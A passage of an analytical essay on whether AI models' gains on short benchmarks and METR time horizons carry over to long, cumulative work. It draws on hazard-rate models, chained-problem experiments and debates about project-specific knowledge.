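Prediction gets worse as the new questions get less familiar, although all 20 benchmarks are fairly similar. They include law-school and university entrance exams, science questions and puzzles about dates. In the first variant, the AUROC for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, fell from 0.851 on familiar tasks to 0.671 on unseen benchmarks. A predictor given no information about the reasoning or knowledge a question requires still does moderately well (last row of the table), and Zhou and colleagues conclude that many benchmarks partly measure things like lucky guesses and questions already in the training data.

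ADeLe helps explain why a gain on one test may not appear on another with a similar name. Microsoft reports that a model can score above 90% on an undemanding reasoning test and below 15% on a demanding one. A forecaster who saw only the first score might think the model had mastered reasoning. But none of ADeLe's 18 scales measures how many stages of a task depend on earlier ones. One scale rates the demand for conceptualisation, learning and abstraction, but only within a single question.

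The index and the profiles therefore can't detect changes in an ability that no benchmark tests. Suppose success on every benchmark depends only on ability A, while success on a cumulative project also depends on a separate ability B, which is building on what was learned earlier in the project. Benchmark scores would rise together as A improved, and a single factor would explain them almost perfectly. The fit would be just as good whether B had doubled or not improved at all. Only scores on cumulative tasks could show whether B exists as a separate ability and whether it matters.

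### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) makes a more direct comparison. It applies METR's method to published scores on nine benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and using ordinary computer programs through a screen. Where the scores were detailed enough, METR estimated both the horizon and the slope. Where it had only an overall percentage, it assumed the average slope from its own tasks. It used a different method for Tesla's driver-assistance system.

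The horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and software were between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons for using a computer visually were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's system doubled only about every 20 months, while the horizon for a mock version of the AIME, an American mathematics contest, doubled about every three months. METR found no domain in which growth was clearly slower than exponential.

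Computer use appears to lag behind the more intellectual domains by a constant amount of time. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, which take just under two years at four months each. METR also put the lag at about two years. Inaccurate mouse clicks may have caused it. The creators of OSWorld, one of the two computer-use benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures they examined to such clicks. A model that knew what to do but kept missing the button would seem to have a very short horizon, and better clicking could lengthen it quickly.

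Progress in driving looks closer to the slower rate. In five years, a horizon that doubles every 20 months grows 8-fold, while one that doubles every four months grows about 33,000-fold. A forecaster who applied the software rate to driving would overestimate the horizon by a factor of about 4,000. But driving is not very cumulative, because a driver needs only a little of what happened an hour ago to handle the next junction. Progress can therefore be slow for reasons unrelated to dependency depth, and a slow trend on a cumulative task would not by itself show that depth was the cause.

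Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its accuracy would not fall to 50% until videos were more than 1,000 minutes long, a far longer 50% time horizon than models of the same generation had on software tasks. METR did not consider this horizon meaningful. It suspected that the number of basic steps needed to answer a question does not grow with the length of the video, so a model may need to find the same two or three scenes in an hour of footage as in two minutes.

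METR expected all benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, and did not know whether the gap was a constant factor or a difference in the rate of progress. Researchers may also tend to publish benchmarks in areas where they expect progress soon. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that none of the nine benchmarks covers. METR expected horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

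*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) extends the evidence to a wider range of jobs, using workers' evaluations of how well models did thousands of labour-market tasks. Success rates rose quickly and at a similar pace for tasks of every length. By one calculation, the length of task that models could do doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's trend. But at an 80% success rate, that length never exceeded about five minutes during the study.

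Such a fast doubling time can come from a modest improvement. Suppose a model's success rate falls by only 3 percentage points each time a task doubles in length. If a new model does 6 points better at every length, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time doubles twice, becoming four times as long. If success fell by 12 points per doubling, the same improvement would lengthen it by only half a doubling. The paper therefore mainly measures progress by the change in success rates. For a forecaster, the similar pace of improvement across task lengths is more reassuring than the 2.7-month doubling time, because it gives no sign that progress stops at the longer tasks in the sample.

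*Think Fast* (2026) measures what models can do without first writing out their reasoning, and finds that their time horizon doubles every 373 days. That is about twice the 182 days it takes as METR's figure for agents with full use of tools. The two sets of tasks differ, and growth rates in *Think Fast* also vary by domain, so the missing reasoning may explain only part of the gap. Still, the result suggests that some of the growth in METR's horizons depends on letting models reason in writing and use tools. Whether these help as much with cumulative work depends on how well text can record the understanding built up during a project.

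### Mathematics from contests to open problems

Mathematics is close to a natural experiment on whether gains carry over. Its problems range from contest questions that a gifted teenager can solve in an hour to conjectures that specialists have failed to settle for decades, and the standard for a valid proof is the same at every level. If gains on short problems did not carry over at all, models would have mastered the contests and then made no progress beyond them.

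Gains continued on harder problems. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recounts that official judges at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the criteria they used for human contestants. The contest requires full proofs, so the models could not succeed by guessing a number. The hardest part of Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath, Tier 4, contains research-level problems. The Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026) reports in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best model scored about 5% when Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. Between those dates, Epoch AI corrected the set and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but that cannot account for a rise of this size.

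The speed of this rise counts heavily against a strict version of the critics' view. It took only 14 months, on research-level problems that many people would have expected to require a different kind of competence from contest questions. The rise also shows that a low score is a poor guide to future performance. In July 2025, a model that failed 95% of the problems could have been at a permanent limit or about a year away from solving nearly all of them.

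Tier 4 problems have known answers, however, and someone had to state each one precisely enough for an answer to be marked. Epoch AI has since collected open problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, but for which a program can check a proposed solution. A model cannot have memorised the answers to these problems, but it still has a precise statement and an automatic check, which give it a clear target and let it discard failed attempts.

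In October 2026, OpenAI went beyond benchmarks by publishing 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians still have to read those arguments, so the 722 manuscripts cannot all be counted as confirmed discoveries.

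Checking a proof shows that a theorem follows from its definitions, but not that the definitions were worth introducing or that anyone can use them to solve other problems. In the 1830s Évariste Galois explained which polynomial equations have solutions in radicals by studying the symmetries among their roots, and the concept of a group that grew out of this work became useful throughout mathematics. Confirming his theorem with a proof checker would not have shown that groups would matter in crystallography. That became clear only after other people had spent decades building on the idea.

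Solving a stated problem and building new concepts also overlap. Proving a hard conjecture may require inventing the right mathematical object, and a long proof can have considerable depth, since a later lemma may make no sense without the earlier ones. Some of OpenAI's manuscripts may contain new ideas of this kind. The number of solved problems can't show how many do, because a proof that cleverly combines known techniques and one that opens up a field each count as one solved problem. Better evidence would be other mathematicians using a model's definitions in their own work, or the model itself building on them across a series of papers.

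Mathematics also has two features that help gains carry over more easily than in most cumulative work. Its early stages are in textbooks and papers, so a model may start a research problem having already learned most of the concepts it needs. It can also check many of its steps without running an experiment or waiting for a colleague. The lidar engineer who spent weeks developing concepts for one unusual device had neither advantage. Results in mathematics are therefore good evidence that gains can carry over to very hard problems, but weaker evidence that they carry over to projects whose early stages nobody has written down.

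### AI research

Research on AI is less clearly defined than mathematics, because someone has to decide what is worth testing and what the results mean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected the work on both questions. Repeating one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result.

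Critics would predict this pattern of strong performance on the parts that resemble METR's tasks and weak performance on the whole. But two projects are a very small sample. The judges had also spent months on the same questions, so they may have held the agents to a higher standard than an outside reviewer would. And the rejections alone don't show whether the agents failed to build up an understanding of the problem or made ordinary mistakes of judgement, which a better model might avoid.

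OpenAI has much more data, but it comes from the company's own measurements. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI announced that it had achieved its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), more than half of the successful agent tasks of four to eight hours needed human intervention.

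That last figure allows a rough comparison with METR's scale. If more than half of the successes needed help, the agents succeeded without it on fewer than half of all the tasks, whatever their overall success rate. For example, if they succeeded on 80 tasks out of 100 but needed help on 45 of those, they completed only 35 on their own. By METR's usual criterion of a 50% success rate without help, their horizon on this work would be shorter than these tasks, while the best models' horizons on METR's own suite were at least 16 hours. The comparison assumes that the agents would have failed without the interventions, but researchers may sometimes have stepped in just to save time. Even so, it suggests that agents do considerably worse on tasks that arise during a research programme than on tasks that come with a complete brief.

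A forecast depends more on whether the gap is closing than on its size. Naam (2026), in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, reads OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as showing that the 80% horizon has not grown, whereas in METR's original data it grew as fast as the 50% horizon. If Naam is right, progress on the tasks METR tests follows a different trend from progress on the tasks OpenAI's researchers need done.

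The 80% horizon can stay flat even as models make real progress on longer tasks. Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of four hours and an 80% horizon of one hour. If its successor has a 50% horizon of 16 hours but a slope half as steep, its 80% horizon is still one hour. The newer model sometimes completes much longer tasks, but a researcher who needs dependable results can't give it longer tasks than before. OpenAI's staff may also give better models harder tasks of the same length, which would hold the measured horizon down even as the models improved. The flat 80% horizon is therefore a reason not to assume that METR's growth rate applies to research, but it doesn't show that models have reached a limit.

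### Why short tests tell us more about people

Employers routinely use an exam, an interview or a week-long trial to judge how someone will do over years of work, and people who do well on these tend to do better in the job. Models now pass many exams and could pass many work trials, but they can do far fewer jobs, so the same test seems to predict much less about a model than about a person.

Part of the explanation is that, as Zhou and colleagues note, most human capabilities and traits correlate highly, so researchers usually need very few dimensions to describe differences between people. Adults also form a fairly stable population, so a relation between test scores and job performance that held for last year's applicants will probably hold for this year's. The population of language models, however, changes with every generation. Zhou and colleagues cite two analyses of language models,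 done only months apart. One found three underlying factors and the other found a single general factor, a difference that Zhou and colleagues think most likely came from the choice of models.

Preparation also affects what a score measures. An applicant may practise for an aptitude test for a few weeks, but her score mostly reflects years of doing other things. Developers can train a model on enormous numbers of problems that resemble the test, which makes its score a better guide to how it handles that type of problem and a worse guide to how it handles everything else. Something similar happens when a school teaches only to the exam.

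The most important difference for cumulative work is in abilities that a week-long trial does not measure, such as remembering the project next month, learning whom to ask about the billing system, and no longer proposing an idea that failed in March. Employers don't need to test applicants for these abilities, because nearly everyone who can do the trial has them to some degree. They can safely infer a good year from a good week because a person's second month usually goes better than the first. A model with fixed weights may begin each session where it began the last one, except for what its harness has saved, so it could do excellent work in its first week and not improve over the rest of the year.

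Forecasters can still use short tests, but they need data on models to relate test scores to performance in real jobs, since the relation found in people depends on abilities that models may lack. To establish carry-over, they could show that job performance has risen in step with test scores over several generations of models. OpenAI's research tasks offer an early comparison of this kind, and Naam reads the results so far as evidence against the forecasters' view.

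## How reliability on single steps becomes success on long tasks

A model that does well on short pieces of work may still fail at a long task, because the long task gives it more chances to make a mistake. The simplest way to describe this treats a task as a series of steps that must all go right. If each step succeeds with probability p and errors are independent, a model completes n steps with probability p^n. The number of steps that it completes half the time is therefore:

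n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

A model that gets 99% of steps right has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, and raising its accuracy to 99.9% extends that to about 693 steps. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can complete at a given success rate.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that small gains in single-step accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model can complete. If accuracy rose from 99% to 99.9%, a single-step benchmark score would rise by less than one percentage point. Progress would seem to have stalled, although the model could now do tasks ten times as long. Halving the error rate every four months would be enough to double the horizon every four months.

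The formula assumes that p stays constant and that models never repair their errors. Suppose a model makes a mistake on 1% of steps but corrects 90% of them before they do any harm. Its effective error rate is 0.1%, so it gets as far as a model that is right on 99.9% of steps. But if p drops as the task goes on, the model will fail sooner than the formula predicts.

Errors compound this way even when the steps are unrelated. A programmer who has a 99% chance of fixing each of 64 unrelated bugs will fix all of them only 53% of the time. Errors compound because every step must be right, so the effect matters much less to an employer who is happy with 63 fixed bugs. A model whose results match the formula may therefore have no special skill at cumulative work. But if models do worse than the formula predicts when later steps depend on earlier ones, the dependence itself is probably causing some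 of the failures.

### Constant and falling hazard rates

The philosopher Toby Ord applied the same idea to METR's time horizons, with human working time in place of steps. In his model the hazard rate, which is the chance of a fatal error in the next stretch of a task given that none has happened so far, stays constant. The chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is then:

S(t) = 2^(−t/H)

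Here H is the 50% horizon. Success is 80% when t is about 0.32 × H, so every model's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon.

Claude Opus 4.5 does not fit the constant-hazard prediction. METR originally gave it a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes if the hazard is constant. METR's figure for the 80% horizon was 27 minutes, about 0.09 times the 50% horizon. Opus 4.5 did worse on short tasks and better on very long ones than a constant-hazard model with the same 50% horizon would.

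A Weibull model, which engineers use to describe how long machine parts last, allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/H)^k)

The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises during the task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. For Opus 4.5, k is ln(0.32) / ln(0.093), or about 0.48, so the hazard drops by about 30% whenever the time spent on the task doubles. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, the model would succeed 26% of the time, compared with 6% under a constant hazard. These figures predate METR's correction of March 2026, but even if that correction lowered the 50% horizon by the full 20% and left the 80% horizon unchanged, k would still be only about 0.53.

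A falling hazard would help forecasters. It might mean that most fatal errors happen early, for instance when a model misreads the instructions, and that an agent still on track after an hour will probably stay on track.

But a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose that every task has a constant hazard, and that at every length the 50% horizon is one hour for half the tasks and 16 hours for the other half. Overall, the 50% horizon is about three hours and the 80% horizon about 40 minutes. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is then 0.22, which would give a k of about 0.75. The hazard appears to fall, though it is constant within each task, because most of the successes at longer lengths come from the easier tasks. A wider spread of difficulty can lower the ratio to that of Opus 4.5. METR's tasks of equal length vary widely in difficulty for models,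 and this variation probably explains at least part of the gap.

METR also derives both horizons from one S-shaped curve, so the ratio between them only restates the curve's slope. A curve of this form always has a falling hazard at long enough task lengths, whatever the data look like, so it cannot reveal a hazard that keeps rising. To find one, researchers would need the raw success rates and, ideally, a record of when the fatal error occurred in each run.

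If critics of the extrapolation are right that the difficulty of cumulative work dominates, the hazard (the chance of a fatal error at each stage) should rise with dependency depth. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of a fatal error at the first of ten stages. If that chance stays at 5%, the model finishes all ten stages 60% of the time. If it grows by five percentage points per stage, the model finishes only 3% of the time. After three stages, however, the success rates are still 86% and 73%, so a small test of shallow tasks might not distinguish the two cases. Longer tasks need not be deeper, so the hazard could fall with length and still rise with depth. Experiments that control the number of dependent steps are therefore more informative about the effect of depth than METR's curve.

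### Carrying out a plan that someone else supplies

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they cannot work out what to do or because they make mistakes while doing it. They designed a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. Each model received a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the researchers gave the model a word, and it had to look up the word's number and add that number to a running total.

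Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet when they had to answer without first writing out their reasoning, even the best openly available model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half its runs. By the formula, that corresponds to an accuracy of at most about 95% per turn, well below its first-turn accuracy. Larger models lasted longer than smaller ones, although the smaller ones already had all the knowledge the task required.

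Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the run went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that some histories were entirely correct and others contained a chosen share of errors. With a correct history, models were still somewhat less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, presumably because the text was longer. They did worse still when the history contained more errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A language model learns in training to continue text plausibly, and after a series of wrong answers, a plausible continuation may be another wrong answer.

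Larger models coped better with long histories, but earlier errors still lowered their accuracy. In Qwen models trained to reason before answering, however, accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reasoning models could also do many more steps at once. Sinha and colleagues gave models all the words together and measured the longest list they could add with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5 was equally likely to make an error at every step, it made about one error in 10,000 steps.

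These results favour the forecasters, because a failure that looked like a basic limit went away with a different kind of training. But the reasons for the improvement may not apply to cumulative work. The reasoning models did not refer back to their earlier answers, which Sinha and colleagues think may be why errors in those answers did no harm. Deleting older turns from the context window also helped models that did not reason first, but the researchers point out that a fixed cut-off only works for tasks where later steps don't depend on much earlier ones. In cumulative work, such as learning a new branch of mathematics, a person has to keep using earlier conclusions, including any that are wrong.

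A long list of numbers also doesn't have to be added in sequence, since several people could each add part of it and then combine their totals. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that a model could in theory do much of the addition in parallel. They therefore repeated the experiment with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to shortcut, and found a similar benefit from reasoning. They consider improvement on their task necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks.

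Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic settings. Sinha and colleagues reviewed other researchers' notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that roughly 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled it. In one, an agent shopping online kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. These estimates are rough because it is often debatable which step in a run was wrong.

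An agent that can write code could hand the arithmetic to a short program. Such tools help less when the model still has to describe the situation to them correctly. In *SokoBench*, Monti and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models tools for checking and solving planning problems and found only modest improvements. They suggest that longer reasoning alone might not overcome the difficulty of tracking state over many simple steps.

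### Chains of dependent problems

Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) made the steps harder and linked them. In *h1*, they chained school mathematics problems so that each answer became a number in the next question. In one example, the model first works out how much a babysitter earned, then how much more money a girl needs for a wallet that costs ten times that amount. Her shortfall becomes the number of pages in a letter, and the model then works out how many pages the writer sends in a year.

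Qwen-2.5-3B, a small model, solved 82.8% of single problems. If errors were independent it should have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains and 56.7% of three-problem chains, but it solved 35.1% and 20.1%. Motwani and colleagues conclude that chains require something besides the ability to solve each problem, such as keeping track of intermediate values. They write the chance that everything is still correct after step j as:

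s_j = p × σ_j × s_(j−1)

Here p is the chance of solving a problem on its own, and σ_j is the reliability of whatever extra skill step j requires. If every σ_j is 1, this reduces to the simple formula. For Qwen-2.5-3B, the figures for two-problem chains imply a σ of about 0.51.

The same data give a rough test of whether the hazard rises with depth. Dividing the accuracy at each chain length by the accuracy at the length before, and subtracting the result from 1, gives the failure rate on the added problem. That rate is 17% for the first problem, then 58%, 43%, 67% and 47% for the next four. The hazard jumps as soon as one problem depends on another, then shows no clear trend. The later figures are noisy because the model solved so few long chains, but they suggest that dependence itself makes failure much more likely, with little sign that the fifth problem is harder than the second.

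In *R-Horizon*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 25 stronger models on harder problems. They linked the problems into chains by replacing a number needed to solve each one with a formula based on the previous answer, and counted a chain as correct only if every answer was correct. On the 2025 AIME, the accuracy of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 fell from 87.3% on single problems to 24.6% on chains of five. If errors had been independent and occurred at the single-problem rate, its accuracy on these chains would have been about 51%.

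The penalty varied between contests. Qwen3-235B-Thinking fell from 93.7% to 69.2% on the 2024 contest, close to the 72% expected if errors were independent. On the 2025 contest it fell from 92.3% to 29.2%, far below the expected 67%. The chains were built the same way and were equally long, so a fixed penalty per link cannot explain the difference. The 2024 problems may have taken less of the model's attention. The model may also have seen some of them in training, which Lu and colleagues raise as a possible reason why models got the last answer right after getting an earlier one wrong.

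Lu and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter model on linked and unlinked sets of mathematics problems, which comes closest to separating depth from length. The model did worse than the simple formula predicts on both, and significantly worse on the linked sets. Solving many problems in one answer was therefore hard in itself, and the links made it harder. The comparison would be worth repeating on the best models of 2026, because this model was small.

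Most of the errors in the chains were ordinary mistakes within a problem. Errors in passing a value from one problem to the next were comparatively rare, though they became more common in longer chains. On more than half the problems, the models never re-examined anything before the current one, so an earlier mistake could easily go uncorrected.

The benchmark LongCoT shows a similar contrast with more recent models. The best models can handle each of its steps on its own, but they scored under 10% on the benchmark when it was released. This isn't strong evidence of a permanent limit, because low scores at launch sometimes rise quickly, as they did on FrontierMath.

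### Training short to work long

If solving a chain of problems only required solving each problem in turn, training on single problems should also improve performance on chains. Motwani and colleagues compared training on single problems alone with a curriculum that began with single problems, then moved to chains of two, and so on up to five, using the same amount of computation for both.

| Problems in the chain | Before training | If errors were independent | After training on single problems | After training on chains |
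|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.8% | 82.8% | 86.8% | 86.0% |
| 2 | 35.1% | 68.5% | 37.1% | 58.5% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 56.7% | 21.4% | 36.4% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 47.0% | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| 5 | 3.6% | 38.9% | 3.9% | 9.8% |

Lu and colleagues also found, with a different model, that training on single problems barely helped with chains. The training raised the model's score on the 2024 AIME from 48.3% to 57.9%, but its score on pairs of problems rose only from 16.4% to 16.7%. This is direct evidence that gains on self-contained tasks can fail to carry over to a longer task, even one made up entirely of those same tasks.

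Training on chains worked much better, though, and it required no new problems. In Lu and colleagues' experiment, training on pairs raised scores to 34.1% on pairs and 65.4% on single problems, higher than training on single problems did. Some of the skill also transferred to other work. After the curriculum, Motwani and colleagues' model solved 47.1% of a set of propositional logic problems, up from 22.9%, and doubled its score on the 2024 AIME to 10.5%. But it got slightly worse at geometry and still scored far below the independent-error prediction on long chains.

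Together, the two experiments suggest that performance on chains of problems lags behind single-problem scores but can still improve. A forecaster relying on single-problem scores would have been too optimistic about chains, but developers who noticed the shortfall could reduce it with little effort. METR's trend may already include some of this improvement, since companies now train models on long tasks as well as short ones. However, both training experiments used small models, and the gains may be larger or smaller for the best models.

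They are also relevant to the old disagreement about whether the training needed for long tasks must grow at least in proportion to their length. If only a correct final answer is rewarded, a model that gets each step right half the time earns a reward on a ten-step chain about once in 1,000 attempts and learns almost nothing from the rest. Motwani and colleagues show, in a simplified mathematical model, that the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with chain length if a language model trains directly on the longest chains, but only polynomially if it masters each length before moving to the next.

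*On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, isolates the effect of task length by varying the number of actions needed while keeping the decision rules and reasoning the same. Its tasks included Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Increasing the length alone made training unstable. The model had trouble finding a successful sequence of actions, and it was hard to determine during training which early decisions had contributed to the outcome.

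Training was more stable when the agent could bundle several actions into one, and also when the goal was divided into subgoals. Models trained on shorter versions of a task often handled longer versions without further training. This supports the commenter under Ngo's post who thought that developers could train mostly on short tasks and add a little practice on long ones. But someone has to know which bundles and subgoals are useful, which is easier for Sudoku than for an original research project. And because the decision rules were the same at every length, the study provides little evidence about tasks whose later stages require a model to understand something new.

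### Why long tasks are harder for models

Models do worse on tasks that take people longer, and at least five explanations fit this finding. These explanations lead to different forecasts for cumulative work because some concern only the length of a task, while others concern what a model has to know.

One possibility is that more steps bring more chances for a random failure. This must be part of the explanation, as it is for people, but the simple version does not fit the evidence well. It assumes that an hour of human work always contains about the same number of steps for a model. It also does not explain why horizons are so much shorter for visual computer use than for software, unless the error rate per step differs greatly between the two. In the chain experiments, most models did much worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

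A second explanation is that developers have trained models mostly on short tasks, so on a long run, a context window full of a model's own earlier work may be unlike anything in its training. There is good controlled evidence for one form of this problem, self-conditioning. Training also seems to reduce it, so if it is the main cause, the trend should continue as developers train models on longer runs.

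Models may also do worse on long tasks because they manage time and effort poorly. Writing a five-minute script takes little strategy, but someone with eight hours to improve a machine-learning system must decide when to abandon an approach. Lu and colleagues found that models spent too much of their reasoning on the early problems in a chain, and that even DeepSeek-R1 did not divide it sensibly. Some models stopped before answering every problem. A model divided its effort better after training on chains, so this too looks like a skill that developers can improve.

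Long tasks also tend to require more judgement. A one-minute programming task may be a single function with an obvious test, while a month-long one may involve talking to the client and writing code that others will have to maintain. The chain experiments don't test this kind of judgement, because every answer in them is a number that a program can check. If judgement is the main obstacle, models could become nearly perfect at chains and still disappoint people who give them month-long projects.

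The remaining explanation is that longer tasks need more specialised knowledge, much of it practical know-how that is hard to look up. This seems unlikely to explain much of METR's results, since models know a great deal about cryptography and machine learning, the fields many of the long tasks come from. It is more plausible for ordinary workplaces. This explanation comes closest to the critics' argument but is not quite the same. Better training data could give a model a specialist's know-how, if anyone has written it down, but not what a project team has yet to discover.

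The evidence is strongest for self-conditioning and the poor division of effort, and training reduced both. This gives the forecasters some support, but the evidence is strongest there partly because these problems are easier to test. Nobody has an equally clean experiment in which the later steps require better judgement or knowledge that the model had to build up itself.

### What a chain leaves out

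The problems in these chains depend on one another, so a chain of five has more dependency depth than five separate questions. But only a number passes from one problem to the next. Someone who skipped the babysitting problem could solve the one about the wallet if a colleague told her only that the answer was ten. Given all the intermediate answers, five people could solve the five problems at the same time.

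In a chained mathematics problem, the model could do every step in isolation, and the danger is a slip. In the lidar project described earlier, however, some of the later steps would have been beyond an engineer who joined in the seventh week, no matter how careful he was. He could have read a list of every result so far and still been unable to say what would follow from a laser with lower peak power, because he lacked the concepts his colleague had formed while getting those results.

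The researchers also choose and order the steps in a chain. In research, deciding on the next step is often most of the work, and it depends on what was learned from earlier steps. A wrong choice may look reasonable for weeks. The step-reliability formula cannot represent this well, because it assumes a list of steps that would lead to success if each went right.

A model could learn to solve chains of a thousand familiar problems without getting better at forming concepts for an unfamiliar device. High scores on such chains would remove one reason to doubt that models can do cumulative work, since a model that loses track of a single number will struggle to keep a growing theory consistent. But they would not show whether the model could build the theory.

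## Knowledge that belongs to one project

Each step in a chained mathematics problem needs only one number from the step before it, but a long workplace project depends on far more of what its earlier stages produced, and much of that knowledge exists nowhere else. Suppose a company has run the same billing program for ten years. The program rounds one customer's invoices down because of a 2019 contract. It calculates tax twice because the last attempt to remove the repetition broke refunds. Only one accountant knows which of its reports people still read. A competent programmer could understand any of these facts within a minute of being told, but no textbook contains them, and she could do real damage by changing the program without knowing them.

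### Whether a newcomer could take over

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has suggested a thought experiment for judging how much a task depends on such knowledge. Alice is working on the task when her employer replaces her with Bob, an intelligent generalist who has never seen it. Byrnes calls the task "tag-team-able" if Bob could carry on smoothly after a short conversation with Alice or a quick look at her notes, no matter when he took over. The list of 64 unrelated bugs easily meets this standard, but the lidar project does not, because Bob would lack the concepts that Alice had spent weeks forming.

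This criterion does not quite separate self-contained tasks from cumulative ones. A newcomer can start a self-contained task from its brief but may not be able to take it over halfway. In METR's example of debugging a complex system, someone who took over in the sixth hour would need to know what their predecessor had ruled out in the first five.

Byrnes expects models to handle long tasks that pass his test, perhaps very long ones. He expects them to struggle, "now and forever", as a task requires more interdependent pieces of knowledge specific to it. Such knowledge isn't on the internet, so the model can't have learned it in training and has to rely on its context window. The connections between the pieces matter as much as their number. A programmer can check a change against 20 independent rules one at a time, but if any two may interact, there are 190 pairs to consider.

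He thinks this explains why models could do so well in programming contests and still disappoint people who worked on large, old programs. A contest problem has to be fully described in its statement, which limits how much peculiar detail it can contain. He says models absorb such detail better than people do over seconds or minutes, but people keep getting better at working with an unfamiliar system for days, weeks and months. Byrnes bases this argument on a more general claim, that real understanding has to be in the weights. *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* illustrates the claim with a model that has to learn linear algebra from textbooks in its context window.

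Byrnes described his test in the discussion below *A Bear Case*, a sceptical forecast that Thane Ruthenis published in 2025. Ruthenis had made a related claim about agency, by which he meant the ability to pursue a goal through a long and changing task. He argued that agency requires staying on target across "long inferential distances", even after the task has become very complex relative to the patterns the worker had memorised at the start. For example, a programmer might begin with familiar ideas such as databases and user accounts, but three months later be thinking about her company's "legacy accounts", which only make sense in light of a merger and two abandoned redesigns. Ruthenis thought models were still about as bad at following such a task as they had been when GPT-3.5 was current. As evidence, he pointed to coding agents that broke down once a program became complex enough and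 to game-playing agents that got stuck in loops.

He also doubted that many real tasks are as easy to hand over as Byrnes's first category suggests. Even if they are, the person doing the work may not know it. An engineer who has found the cause of a fault can explain it to a colleague in half a page. While she is still looking, she may have forty observations and no way to tell which three matter. Deciding what to pass on may take the understanding that a short handover was supposed to make unnecessary.

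Another participant in the thread agreed that this ability was the important one to track but thought models had been gaining it for several years. He expected them to acquire general skills for staying on course as companies trained them by trial and reward in many different environments. He gave about even odds that models could stand in for a really good software engineer at a leading AI company by 2028, and roughly a 30% chance that this would happen in the 2030s. Ruthenis also expected some transfer from such training, but only up to a fixed horizon. He had once thought that reasoning models would learn a compact method for reasoning productively for any length of time. Instead, each model seemed to have its own limit, and OpenAI had to scale up from o1 to o3 to extend it. He suspected that longer horizons would require steeply increasing computation.

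METR's data contradict part of this. Kwa and colleagues read failed runs by two models and sorted them by cause. In 12 of its 31 failures, a November 2023 version of GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work, while o1, released about a year later, did so in 2 of 32. Getting stuck in loops like this is one of Ruthenis's two main examples. Giving up too early rose from 8 failures to 16, although o1 was failing at harder tasks.

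The idea of a fixed horizon is easier to reconcile with the evidence, because in METR's trend each model has a limit and the next model has a longer one. A forecaster only needs companies to keep extending the limit at a price they are willing to pay, even if models never discover a method that works at any length. Ruthenis named a result that might overturn his predictions. He mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of 2025, but he doubted that they would "solve" mathematics as a whole and said he would not know what to expect if they did. The results of 2026 fall short of that, but they come much closer than his forecast suggested.

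Another sceptic could imagine METR's trend continuing until, 21 months later, the best model beat METR's 8-hour tests. But he did not expect that model to reliably do a day of a software engineer's work, even with access to everything on her workstation. He expected horizons on real work to grow too, only more slowly. Models have since passed the 8-hour mark, so he was right about the tests. OpenAI reports that people had to intervene in most of the four-to-eight-hour research tasks its agents completed successfully, which is some evidence that he was also right about real work.

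### Contractors and maintainers

METR has measured how much working time project knowledge saves. Kwa and colleagues took a small set of fixes to METR's internal code, which no model could have seen in training, and assigned them both to the people who regularly maintained the code and to outside contractors. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers.

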